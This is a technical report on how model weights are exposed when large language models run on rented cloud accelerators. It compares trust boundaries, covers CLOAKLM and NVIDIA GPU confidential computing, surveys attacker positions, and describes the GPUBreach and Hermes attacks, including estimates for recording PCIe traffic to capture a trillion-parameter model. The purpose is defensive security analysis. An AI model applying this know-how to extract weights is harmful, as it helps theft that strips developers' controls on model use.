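# Protecting model weights on rented accelerators: the hardware and infrastructure outside the model provider's control

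## How a model is served on rented accelerators

A company stores a large language model as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A comparatively small program runs the model by using the weights to turn a prompt into an answer. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's consent or limits on use. Copying the weights out of a deployment without permission is called exfiltration. Imitating a model by collecting its answers is a separate problem, because it doesn't involve copying the weights.

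Serving a model, or running inference, means keeping it loaded and using it to answer requests. This requires accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs). The leading developers rent much of their supply. A developer that rents accelerators is a tenant, and the company that owns and runs the data centre, servers and networks is the operator. Co-tenants are other customers whose work shares a GPU, server or network with the tenant's. The tenant chooses the software that runs the model, but it does not choose the machines in any detail and mostly cannot inspect them. The weights still have to pass through those machines and stay in them.

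### Who serves on whose hardware

OpenAI runs its models in several other companies' data centres. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) says its NVIDIA systems already run in Microsoft's cloud, Oracle's cloud and CoreWeave, a specialist GPU cloud, and announces a further 3 gigawatts of capacity for inference alone. Under an agreement that OpenAI (2025) valued at $38 billion, Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplies hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA GPUs in clusters that can serve ChatGPT or train new models. Amazon says OpenAI will also use 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own accelerator. Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026) reports that TensorWave, a smaller cloud company, agreed in November 2026 to provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD accelerators over six years.

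Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus gives a similar picture. The company gets most of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, rents NVIDIA GPUs that SpaceX owns, and spreads its work over four families of chip (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). The SpaceX arrangement began with "all the capacity" of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs, according to an Anthropic executive quoted by Axios (*Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, 2026). SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) specified that the machines would serve paying Claude subscribers. In August 2026 Anthropic also signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta, a cloud start-up that had only just launched (Stanciuc, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, 2026).

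These totals cover training as well as serving, so they overstate how much rented hardware holds finished models at any moment. Serving customers accounted for under a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns that the large cloud suppliers compete with it and could "gain insight" into its business and computing needs. Anthropic keeps its weights on these competitors' machines, but the warning covers only commercial information.

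Anthropic has begun to reduce this dependence through a programme called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as essentially setting up its own data centres. Under the leases, though, outside partners secure the buildings and power and continue to manage the sites. Anthropic therefore still relies on an outside operator, though a different and perhaps less awkward one.

### From storage to GPU memory

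The weights start as files in the operator's storage service, where they are normally encrypted. The tenant can usually choose the key. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes an arrangement for Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, in which the customer specifies its own key and Bedrock receives a grant to decrypt with it. This encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but not against software that is authorized to use the key, and some software must be authorized for the model to start.

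The GPUs attach to a host, a server with its own central processor (CPU) and main memory. When the service starts, the tenant's program fetches the files, obtains the key and decrypts the weights into main memory, where they are stored unencrypted. The tenant most commonly rents a virtual machine (VM), a software-defined computer that behaves like a separate server, rather than the whole host. The operator runs a hypervisor, software that divides the host into VMs and assigns memory and devices to each. The tenant administers everything inside its VM, but the hypervisor runs beneath it and, on ordinary hardware, can read the VM's memory.

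The weights move from main memory to the GPU, on most servers over PCIe, the standard link between a host and its devices. The tenant's driver gives the GPU a list of addresses, and the GPU fetches the contents itself by direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read or write memory while the CPU does other work. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that these transfers are unencrypted unless the tenant has turned on confidential computing, a set of hardware protections that encrypts the link. The paper adds that most inference runs without it, but gives no figures.

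NVIDIA's recent racks use a proprietary host link, NVLink-C2C, instead of PCIe to connect its GPUs to its own Grace CPUs. Wccftech lists NVLink-C2C at 900 gigabytes per second and the newest PCIe at 256.

While a model is being served, its weights are held in GPU memory. Large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. The serving software loads the weights once, reads them for every piece of text it generates and never changes them, so the finished model stays in memory for as long as the service runs. PyTorch and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models, place weights in large unbroken blocks in the order they load them. Jain and colleagues argue that a raw copy of the memory is therefore enough to reconstruct the model. They also report that confidential computing on current NVIDIA GPUs controls who may read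 HBM but leaves its contents unencrypted.

A large model needs several GPUs linked to one another. NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and NVSwitch is the switch chip that lets every GPU in a server or rack reach every other one. Traffic between racks runs over InfiniBand or Ethernet with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory with little work by either CPU. These links and switches make up the accelerator fabric.

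The server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), which never carries weights in normal use but still matters for protecting them. It is a small computer with its own network connection that lets the operator turn the server on and off, monitor its condition and update its firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware). It works whether or not the tenant's software is running.

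The operator owns every item on this path. Control over settings is more mixed:

| Component | Form of the weights without confidential computing | Who can configure it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Ciphertext | Tenant sets keys and access rules; operator runs the service |
| Host memory | Plain | Tenant inside its VM; operator through the hypervisor |
| PCIe or NVLink-C2C | Plain | Tenant's driver starts transfers; operator decides which devices attach to which VM |
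| GPU memory | Plain | Tenant's driver and serving software; operator assigns and resets the GPU |
| NVLink and NVSwitch | Plain, when weights cross at all | Mainly the operator |
| RDMA network | Plain, unless somebody adds encryption | Tenant at its own end; operator for switches and separation between customers |
| BMC | Not on the normal path | Operator |

### Why the weights cannot stay encrypted

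A GPU produces text by multiplying a model's weights with numbers that represent the prompt, so it needs the true value of each weight. Well-encrypted weights look like random numbers, and multiplying with them directly gives meaningless results. Some methods, most notably fully homomorphic encryption, can compute on encrypted data, but they require so much extra arithmetic that commercial services running large models use unencrypted numbers.

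The weights could in principle stay encrypted in memory and be decrypted only inside the processor, but speed is an obstacle. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs in Cloud* that each new token requires reading all the weights again. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so a single token requires fewer of the weights, but the tokens of many simultaneous users soon require nearly all of them. Memory speed therefore limits the whole service, and any delay from decryption would slow it further.

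Jain and colleagues call the overhead of encrypting HBM prohibitive, but they base this on how GPUs work, not on measurements. Server CPUs already encrypt main memory for some tenants, though at much lower data rates, so a future GPU might be able to encrypt HBM. Even then, the weights would be unencrypted inside the chip during multiplication.

### A trillion parameters in one rack

Take a model with a trillion parameters and store each in one byte, a common precision for serving. The weights then occupy

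$$10^{12} \text{ parameters} \times 1 \text{ byte} = 10^{12} \text{ bytes} = 1 \text{ TB}.$$

NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, is a widely installed machine for such a model. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives the usable memory of each GPU as 278 GB, so 1,000 GB of weights need at least four GPUs. NVIDIA lists 372 GB per pair of GPUs for the slightly older GB200, so the same weights need at least six.

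Four GPUs leave only about 112 GB for everything else, mainly the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results about the text so far so the GPUs don't have to recalculate them for each token. Noor and colleagues put this cache at tens of gigabytes for a single long conversation, so four GPUs could hold only a handful of those at once. Eight GPUs leave more than 1.2 TB, and a practical service would probably use eight or more. One copy of the weights takes up a twentieth of the full rack's memory, which is about 20 TB.

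If the tenant splits the weights evenly across four GPUs, each GPU holds 250 GB. At start-up the files cross the storage network into host memory, and each quarter then crosses the link between CPU and GPU once. The newest PCIe carries 256 GB per second in both directions combined, so transferring a quarter would take about two seconds at full speed. Actual starts are much slower. Noor and colleagues say a service takes tens of seconds to minutes to bring up a new copy from nothing. Once the weights are in place, each GPU reads its quarter from HBM into the processor repeatedly for as long as the service runs. At HBM's maximum of 8 TB per second, one complete pass takes about 31 milliseconds, which allows up to thirty passes a second.

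If the tenant splits every layer of the model across all four GPUs, each one computes part of a layer's result, and the four must exchange and add up their parts before the next layer can begin. These intermediate results, called activations, cross NVLink and NVSwitch. They are small. At 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, a plausible figure for a model of this size, one exchange carries 32 kilobytes per token, and two exchanges in each of a hundred layers add up to 6.4 megabytes per token. Someone who recorded this traffic would learn a good deal about users' conversations but would not capture the weights themselves.

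Weights do sometimes cross the fabric, however. Jain and colleagues note that RDMA networks carry both activations and pieces of the model between machines, for instance when a model spans racks. A tenant can also start a new copy of the model by sending it weights from a copy that is already running. Buck, in *Microsoft Azure Unveils World’s First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*, gives the speed between racks as 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second for each GPU. At that rate, a single port can move the full terabyte of weights in ten seconds.

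The rack contains more than GPUs. For its own version, NVIDIA lists nine NVLink switches, 72 InfiniBand ports, a management controller for the host and 18 BlueField-3 cards. The BlueField cards are network cards with their own processors, on which operators can run storage and networking software that the tenant can't access. Many of these parts run their own firmware, none of which the tenant supplies.

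Vera Rubin, the successor to GB300, brought in $20 billion in a single quarter, as Shilov reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It keeps the layout of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs to a rack, according to 박 in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (2026), so the path through the rack stays much the same.

### Forms of rental

How much of this machinery a tenant shares, and how much of it the tenant can configure, depends on what it has rented.

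The smallest unit a customer can rent is a share of one GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits a chip into hardware partitions for different users, while simpler methods let several programs take turns or run side by side. A 1 TB model does not fit on even a whole GPU, so renting a share is only relevant to small models.

For larger models, the standard product is a VM with whole GPUs attached. The tenant has those GPUs to itself but may share the host or network switches with other tenants, and the hypervisor belongs to the operator. Even very large hardware may be rented with a hypervisor. For example, Microsoft offers its GB300 racks, which it installed for OpenAI's inference, as a series of VMs.

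On a bare-metal server, the tenant's operating system runs directly on the machine, without a hypervisor, and no other customer uses that machine at the same time. The operator still controls the baseboard management controller (BMC), the firmware and the network, and it may have rented the same server to another customer the week before.

Renting a whole rack also gives one tenant all the GPUs behind a set of NVLink switches. Anthropic goes further at Colossus 1, where it is the only tenant on the building's accelerators. This largely removes the risk from other customers, but not the risk from SpaceX's staff, management systems and physical access to the machines.

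In the last form, the operator runs the model itself, so the developer is hardly a tenant. AWS's *Data protection* explains that, for Bedrock, AWS owns and operates a separate deployment account for each model provider in each region and copies the provider's software into it after delivery. The provider has no access to these accounts. This keeps customers' prompts hidden from the provider, but it also prevents the provider from monitoring its own model there, so it must rely on AWS's controls and its contract with AWS. Developers accept these or similar terms because the clouds bring customers. By October 2026, OpenAI was offering its models through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026).

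Another company may operate between the model developer and the owner of the hardware. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes start-ups that lease capacity from cloud firms and resell it. A developer that serves its model through one of them depends on the start-up's software and staff, and on the hardware of an operator with which it may have no contract.

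### Why serving exposes weights more than training does

Training also puts weights on accelerators, often rented ones, but Jain and colleagues consider weights more exposed during serving. They argue that weights in training change constantly and stay within a few closely managed clusters, while a served model is finished and has many copies that remain on other companies' machines for long periods.

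Part of this contrast is overstated. OpenAI rents AWS clusters for both training and serving, so a model in training may well be on an outside operator's hardware too, and the last checkpoint of a training run is the same file that later goes into service. The difference in the number of copies is real, though. Buck puts the Azure cluster at 4,608 GPUs. If all of them served the trillion-parameter model in groups of eight, the cluster would hold 576 complete copies, and a leading developer uses many clusters.

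The weights of a served model are identical at every site and do not change while the model is in service, which also helps an attacker. Someone who can obtain only small pieces can collect them slowly and from several sites. This would not work during training, because every step changes the weights, and pieces captured on different days would not fit together into one working model. Each full copy of a served model is also equally useful to an attacker, so good protection at most sites does not make up for poor protection at one.

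## Where the trust boundary runs

The operator owns nearly everything on the path the weights take, but the tenant has to trust only some of it. A network switch can do little harm if the tenant encrypts the traffic that crosses it, but a hypervisor that can read the VM's memory can expose the weights. The trust boundary separates components whose misbehaviour would break the protection from those whose misbehaviour it should withstand. Its position depends on what the tenant has rented, which defences it has turned on and which attackers it is defending against.

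### Control, trust and verification

Control is the ability to decide what a component does. A tenant controls its serving program because it can install a different version. Verification means checking evidence about what a component is and what it is running. In the cloud this evidence comes mostly from attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about its identity, software and settings.

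In the security sense, a tenant trusts a component if that component's failure could expose the weights, whether or not the tenant has good reason for confidence in it. TechTarget's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* similarly describes "trusted" components as critical to a system's security but not necessarily secure.

A tenant can control how a VM is configured without being able to verify it. For some time, AWS customers could configure a VM to shut out their own administrators but couldn't check that a particular running VM had that configuration. In September 2025, AWS introduced instance attestation, which lets customers check this, including on VMs with GPUs (AWS, 2025). Customers can also set AWS's key service to withhold decryption keys from any VM that fails the check.

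*SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidential VMs of Microsoft, AWS and Google, and found both mismatches in AWS's product. A confidential VM is one whose memory the CPU encrypts and shields from the hypervisor. AWS customers could configure secure boot, which allows a machine to start only software with approved signatures, but the hardware's signed evidence covered only the VM's firmware, so it was the same whatever they had chosen. Customers could not replace the firmware, but AWS had published its source code, so they could rebuild it and confirm that the result matched the evidence.

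Google's firmware was closed source, so customers could only compare the evidence with a reference value from Google. A match confirmed that the VM was running Google's firmware, but not what that firmware did. Microsoft placed a closed-source layer between the VM and the hardware. Customers depended on this layer completely but could not change or check it.

The comparison deals only with the CPU side and predates AWS's instance attestation, which now covers much more of the customer's software. However, instance attestation relies on NitroTPM, a security module. Eisoldt and colleagues point out that this module runs outside the confidential VM and that the hypervisor manages it. The customer can therefore verify its software this way only if it already trusts AWS's hypervisor.

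### The trusted computing base

Everything inside the trust boundary makes up the trusted computing base (TCB). NIST, the US standards agency, defines the TCB in its glossary as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. For weights on an ordinary rented VM, the TCB includes the serving program and all its libraries, the VM's operating system, the GPU driver, the hypervisor, several kinds of firmware and the chips. In practice, it also includes every employee of the operator who can administer the host.

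Confidential computing tries to shrink the trusted computing base. The Linux kernel document *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* describes a misbehaving host as a new type of attacker, outside the VM's trusted computing base. Ideally, the customer has to trust only the hardware vendor, but Eisoldt and colleagues found that none of the five products they examined achieved this. Some put the operator's closed-source software inside the protected VM, and others left parts of the VM out of the signed evidence, so the operator remained in the trusted computing base.

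Trust can also be limited to a purpose. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, guidance for running one company's model on another's machines, describes what each party is and isn't trusted with. The operator is trusted to keep the service available and launch VMs correctly, but not with unencrypted weights, their keys or the contents of memory. The operator can still cut the power or refuse to start the VM, which would seriously harm the tenant's business but would not reveal the weights.

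The same guidance introduces another trusted party, the key-release authority, which hands over the decryption key after checking the attestation evidence. NVIDIA lists a compromised administrator of this service among the threats the design doesn't stop. A tenant that removes the hypervisor from its trusted computing base but lets the operator run the key-release service gains much less protection than it seems to, because it still has to trust the operator with the key.

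### Two published boundaries

Jain, Go and Mahajan propose CLOAKLM, a software defence that scatters the weights around GPU memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They trust the tenant's VM, the host that runs it (including the CPU, operating system, hypervisor and GPU drivers) and the firmware of the GPUs that serve the model. They distrust the physical links, the accelerator fabric and neighbouring machines.

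The paper is not entirely consistent about the hypervisor. Its introduction places the boundary "below and around" the VM, which would leave the hypervisor outside, but the formal threat model treats the hypervisor as trusted. Only the formal version fits the defence. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can read the record of where each piece of memory sits can defeat any defence based on layout alone, and someone in charge of the host may well be able to read it. They say they aim to make reconstructing the model harder, not to guarantee secrecy, and they count CLOAKLM as a success if reconstruction takes more effort than training an equivalent model.

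NVIDIA's GPU Confidential Computing (GPU-CC) sets the other boundary, extending a confidential VM's protection to the GPU. NVIDIA has published only part of the design, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, pieces together a fuller account from patents, source code and experiments. The paper assumes an attacker who may control the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and may read its main memory. This attacker can also watch or alter traffic between the CPU and GPU, reach the GPU's settings through the BMC, install different GPU firmware and move GPUs from one VM to another.

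Only the CPU package, the GPU package (including its HBM) and the confidential VM remain inside the trust boundary. The VM is included because it holds the weights before they reach the GPU and has the authority to configure the GPU. A bug in the tenant's own serving software could let an attacker break into the VM and so defeat GPU-CC without attacking the hardware protections.

Gu and colleagues treat two kinds of attack as out of scope. One is denial of service, since whoever controls the host can always switch it off. The other is opening the chip package to probe the connections or the HBM inside, which they consider technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A tenant that relies on GPU-CC therefore assumes that nobody will succeed in probing inside the package.

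The main disagreement is over whether to trust the hypervisor, which the operator usually runs when the VM is rented. Without GPU-CC, according to Gu and colleagues, host administrators can freely read the GPU's memory over PCIe. CLOAKLM's threat model covers an outsider who attaches a device to that link, but assumes good behaviour from administrators who can read the same memory. That assumption is reasonable for a tenant that runs the host itself, but for one that rents a VM, it leaves out what may be the easiest route to the weights.

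An operator can give reasons for trusting its hypervisor. AWS says its current servers are designed without any mechanism for its staff to access a customer's VM or the data a customer sends to a GPU. As evidence, AWS (2026) cites a 2023 outside review and a component launched in 2026 with a mathematical proof that it keeps VMs isolated. Such evidence may make a tenant more comfortable with the hypervisor, but it remains in the trusted computing base because protecting the weights still depends on it.

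The two boundaries also differ over HBM. GPU-CC leaves it unencrypted and relies on access controls, while CLOAKLM is meant to protect the weights even if an attacker gets past those controls and obtains a raw copy. Jain and colleagues present the defences as complementary, and a tenant could in principle run both. Together they would cover the operator's hypervisor and raw copies of memory, though protection against raw copies would meet only CLOAKLM's weaker standard.

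### The boundaries by component

The third column of the table describes an ordinary VM without confidential computing. "Inside" means that the protection depends on the component.

| Component | Who controls it | Can it reach readable weights? | CLOAKLM | GPU-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's VM, serving software and GPU driver | Tenant | Yes | Inside | Inside |
| Hypervisor and host operating system | Operator | Yes, in main memory and GPU memory | Inside | Outside |
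| Host firmware | Vendors write it; operator installs it | Yes, through the software it starts | Inside | Outside |
| CPU package | Vendor designs it; operator owns it | Yes | Inside | Inside |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA writes and signs it; operator can update it | Yes | Inside | Inside |
| GPU memory (HBM) | Tenant's driver fills it; operator assigns the GPU | Holds them throughout serving | Outside | Inside; probing out of scope |
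| PCIe link | Operator | Carries them at start-up | Outside | Outside |
| NVLink and NVSwitch | Mainly the operator | Only if the tenant sends weights across | Outside | Outside, but unencrypted on older GPUs |
| RDMA network | Tenant at its own end; operator elsewhere | Only if the tenant sends weights across | Outside | Outside; tenant must add encryption |
| BMC | Operator | Not directly, but it can take over the host | Unclear | Outside |
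| Other customers' machines and GPUs | Other customers | Only through a flaw or a wrong setting | Outside | Outside |

It is unclear whether CLOAKLM's threat model covers the BMC. Jain and colleagues distrust all infrastructure that doesn't take part in serving, which includes the BMC. But they exclude attacks that compromise the host or its firmware, and the obvious way to misuse a BMC is to compromise the host.

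GPU firmware is one component that the tenant can verify but not control. The operator can install a different version, but the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and a tenant using GPU-CC can check which version is running. The tenant must still trust NVIDIA to have written that version correctly.

The NVLink row shows a gap between Hopper's protections and its threat model. Gu and colleagues count NVLink and its switches among the places where an attacker might intercept traffic. But on Hopper, the first NVIDIA generation with GPU-CC, the multi-GPU mode encrypts only PCIe traffic, and data moves between GPUs unencrypted. A tenant that spreads a model over several Hopper GPUs therefore has to trust the links between them. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink too, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

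### Positions an attacker might hold

A co-tenant starts with access only to what it has rented. It may share a GPU, a server or just a network with the tenant, and it needs a flaw or a misconfiguration to gain further access. For the largest models, the network is the most likely shared resource because, as Jain and colleagues note, production inference at scale usually occupies whole machines.

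Another GPU on the fabric is a separate position, because one accelerator may be able to read another's memory without running any code on the other's host. Jain and colleagues argue that this could happen where several customers' GPUs share an NVLink domain, a group of GPUs behind the same NVLink switches. They have not yet demonstrated it. The research they cite concerns RDMA, and their own experiments cover only copies of GPU memory and recordings of PCIe traffic.

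On a compromised host, the attacker controls the hypervisor or operating system beneath the tenant's VM, perhaps after breaking into the operator's systems from outside. GPU-CC is largely meant for this case, while CLOAKLM excludes it. Jain and colleagues consider a "non-participating host", but they mean another server in the same infrastructure, not the one running the model.

An insider at the operator doesn't need to break in. Noor and colleagues include rogue administrators among those who can inspect raw memory and extract weights from it. An insider may also be able to log in to the hypervisor, update firmware through the BMC or walk up to the rack. Much of what Gu and colleagues' attacker can do, including updating GPU firmware and reassigning GPUs between VMs, is routine work for a data-centre administrator.

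Physical attacks vary widely in difficulty. An easy one is to record traffic on the PCIe link with an analyser. Nertney and Mandakolathur say these devices are common in the industry, where engineers use them for debugging. They count the use of such devices, on PCIe or on the link to main memory, among the "basic physical attacks" that GPU-CC should withstand, and they exclude only sophisticated attacks. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, however, lists physical attack, without qualification, among the things its design doesn't protect against. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper is more specific about what the hardware does, but a cautious tenant would plan according to the *Trust & Threat Model*.

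An attacker can move from one position to another. A co-tenant that escapes from its VM into the hypervisor gains the much greater access of a compromised host. An attacker's position also determines which published attacks are relevant. Gu and colleagues observe that attacks on GPU caches and on the partitions of a shared GPU typically assume that attacker and victim both have direct access to the same GPU. When a confidential VM has a whole GPU to itself, an outsider would normally have to break into the VM before trying any of these attacks.

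### Bare metal, dedicated racks and operator-run models

On a bare-metal server, the tenant runs the host operating system, so CLOAKLM's assumption of a trusted host becomes much easier to defend. The operator still has the BMC, which according to Nertney and Mandakolathur can give technicians full access to everything in the machine, including a virtual screen and keyboard. GPU-CC blocks the BMC's routes to tenant data on the GPU, but it works only with a confidential VM, which needs a hypervisor. A bare-metal tenant that wants GPU-CC therefore has to supply and run that hypervisor.

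Customers who control more of a machine can also have fewer ways to verify it. NitroTPM, the module behind AWS's instance attestation, did not support bare-metal servers when it launched, so customers who rented a whole machine could not use the module to check it. AWS may have changed this since.

A tenant with a dedicated rack still depends on the operator and may share the RDMA network between racks with other customers. How much confidential computing can help depends on the hardware generation. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that a confidential VM on Blackwell could use at most eight GPUs, enough for a trillion-parameter model. They listed only Intel and AMD processors as suitable hosts, which excludes the GB300 rack because it uses Grace CPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a full rack. Jain and colleagues warn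 that GPU-CC doesn't encrypt InfiniBand or Ethernet traffic beyond the rack, and that a single machine without confidential computing breaks the guarantee for the whole deployment.

The boundary is hardest to apply when the operator serves the model as its own product. In both threat models, the model's owner runs the serving software. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the provider's model in accounts the provider cannot access, so AWS is inside the provider's trusted computing base.

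In NVIDIA's guidance for serving a model on somebody else's platform, the model provider delivers encrypted weights and decides which software may receive the key. The operator runs the machines, and the customer decides where prompts and answers may go. The weights become readable only inside a VM whose contents match what the provider approved. If the confidential VM, the GPU and the key-release service all work as intended, the provider can keep its weights from the operator, and the customer can keep its prompts from the provider.

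### Stealing weights and imitating a model

None of these boundaries stops someone with an ordinary customer account from sending a model many prompts and training another model on its answers. The imitator has to pay for the prompts and the training, and ends up with a different set of weights that behaves more or less like the original. Exfiltration yields the original weights, with all of the model's abilities, including any that the developer has restricted or never offered to customers.

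Some attacks try to deduce the parameters themselves from the model's answers. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for keeping users' prompts private, explicitly excludes these attacks. It treats the weights as easy to keep secret because the model runs on a remote server and users see only its output. This is reasonable if, as *SpliTEE* assumes, the company offering the model also owns the server. On rented hardware, the weights must also be protected from the hardware's operator.

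Theft of the weights and imitation of the model require different defences. Limiting queries can hinder a customer who sends many of them to imitate the model, but it doesn't stop an administrator from reading the weights in GPU memory. Encrypting the PCIe link has no effect on the customer's queries. Side channels, which unintentionally leak information through effects such as timing or contention, can help an imitator without amounting to theft of the weights. According to Jain and colleagues, timing attacks on shared links reveal only coarse properties, such as a model's size or architecture. An imitator could use these to choose a similar design but would still have to train it.

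## The link between the host and the GPU

All the weights have to cross the link between the host and the GPU before a model can answer its first request, and the operator owns that link. Someone who attaches a recording device to the link can copy the weights, but only while they are crossing it. Someone who can send commands over the link can request the contents of the GPU's memory, where the weights stay for as long as the service runs. A defence against one of these attacks may do little against the other. For example, encrypting the link makes a recording useless, but the GPU will still execute a command to copy out its memory unless it also checks who sent the command.

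### When weights cross the link

In ordinary serving, the weights cross the link once, at start-up. Jain and colleagues measured the PCIe traffic of a GPU running vLLM and found that it peaked at about 6 gigabytes per second while the model was loading, then stayed low. The link can carry 32 gigabytes per second in each direction. Someone who attached a recorder after start-up would therefore capture no weights until the service restarted. This gives little protection against the operator, which can restart a host at any time. Large services also start new copies regularly as demand rises and machines fail.

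The weights cross the link more often if a tenant offers more models than its GPUs can hold at once. Each time a request arrives for a model that isn't in GPU memory, the host has to send that model's weights again. This is more likely with small or rarely used models than with a flagship model that is busy all day.

The weights are most exposed when a tenant that is short of GPU memory uses offloading, which means keeping some of the weights in host memory and sending them to the GPU each time the model needs them. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, ran a 14-billion-parameter model this way and measured about 58 gigabytes per second of weights flowing to the GPU almost continuously. At two bytes per parameter the whole model is 28 GB, so a link this busy could carry a full copy in half a second. A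 recorder attached at any moment would capture the offloaded weights repeatedly, which would help an attacker fill gaps and correct errors. But the HBM in a GB300 is well over a hundred times faster than this link, so a large commercial service has a strong performance reason to avoid offloading.

### What an IOMMU limits

During loading, the host's main memory also holds unencrypted weights. Any device with unrestricted direct memory access (DMA), such as a faulty or malicious network card, could read them. The standard protection is an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit that checks each device's memory requests against a table of the pages that device may use. System software maintains the table. The IOMMU translates the requested address into a physical location, or blocks the request if the table has no entry for that address.

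On a rented VM, the hypervisor maintains the IOMMU's tables. The IOMMU can therefore protect the tenant from a misbehaving device or another customer's GPU, but not from the hypervisor. It also doesn't encrypt the transfers it allows, so a recorder on the link can still read them.

An IOMMU restricts a compromised GPU, which could otherwise reach all of the host's memory, to the buffers that the GPU's driver shares with it. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that takes over the host using only writes that the IOMMU permits. Lin and colleagues wrote false messages from the GPU into the shared buffers. NVIDIA's driver trusted the values in those messages without checking them, which eventually gave the attackers full control of the host's operating system.

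Lin and colleagues started with an ordinary program running on the GPU and took over the GPU's memory with Rowhammer, a technique that accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. They did this on one GPU model, the RTX A6000, with error correction turned off, which was the default at two cloud companies. They also assumed that the attacker could learn certain operating system addresses by other means. The part of the attack aimed at the host worked with a wide range of driver versions, and on two other GPUs when the researchers simulated the bit flips.

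A driver that checked everything it received from the GPU would stop the attack from spreading to the host, and error correction would make the bit flips harder to exploit. A tenant that rents whole GPUs is also less exposed, because an outsider would first need a way to run a program on one of them. The protection an IOMMU gives still depends on how safely software handles the memory it leaves open to the GPU.

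### Hermes: recovering models from recorded traffic

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) showed in *Hermes Attack* that a recording of PCIe traffic can be enough to recover a complete model. They placed a commercial bus analyser between a computer and its graphics card and recorded the traffic while the model classified a single image.

Across all the experiments, only 1 to 2% of the data packets that Zhu and colleagues recorded were useful. On one card, a small model for recognizing handwritten digits produced more than a million packets, of which about 20,000 were useful. The packets also arrived out of order and contained no label for the type of layer the GPU was computing. The researchers had already studied models they knew to work out which GPU program belonged to which type of layer. When they saw the same program in the victim's traffic, they could identify the layer, find the address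 of the weights it used and trace that address back to the transfer that had delivered them.

They tried this with three image classifiers on three consumer cards: the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy of original and rebuilt model | Minutes to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 544,522 | 98.25% | 5–11 |
| VGG16 (small photographs) | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 11–17 |
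| ResNet-20 (small photographs) | 274,442 | 91.45% | 6–10 |

Each rebuilt model had exactly the same accuracy as the original on 10,000 test images. The times cover only processing the recording, not the preparatory work. The rebuilt models lacked dropout layers, but these are used only during training.

Zhu and colleagues considered devices sold with a model inside, such as surveillance equipment, rather than cloud servers. The attacker was a customer who owned the device and wanted to stop paying the seller's licence fee. The paper assumes that the host and the GPU are each well protected, which leaves the link between them as the weak point. In a data centre, the equivalent attacker would be someone who can open the server, most likely one of the operator's staff or a contractor.

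Zhu and colleagues named encrypting the link as a defence, but noted that the GPUs then in common use didn't support it. GPU-CC has since made link encryption possible on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs.

### Recording a large language model

The largest model in these experiments had 15 million parameters. A trillion-parameter model has about 67,000 times as many, and the first difficulty is storing the recorded traffic. The analyser had 8 GB of memory, half for each direction of traffic, and Zhu and colleagues reported that a model of about 500 MB generated slightly more traffic than it could hold. They suggested using a newer analyser with 64 GB, or recording a few layers at a time and joining the pieces, but tested neither.

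If a tenant splits a terabyte of weights across four GPUs, 250 GB crosses each link, far more than even the 64 GB analyser can hold. The attacker would need equipment that copies the traffic to disk continuously. At the 6 GB per second that Jain and colleagues saw during loading, 250 GB would take about 42 seconds, and a few solid-state drives together can write that fast. Capturing the signals of a modern PCIe link for that long without losing any is probably harder.

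The attacker would also need either a recorder on every GPU that holds part of the model or one recorder used over several restarts. A single recorder could be enough because the weights of a served model don't change.

A PCIe analyser usually sits between a card and its slot. It has no obvious place on a GB300 rack, where NVLink-C2C connects the CPU and GPU through wires within a single circuit board. Someone would have to tap the board itself, which takes more skill and is more likely to damage it.

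Other changes favour the attacker. Much of the work in Hermes went into finding out how the layers fitted together. A language model consists mostly of blocks with the same structure, and many tenants run their models with the same few open-source programs, so an attacker could learn a lot in advance by studying public models.

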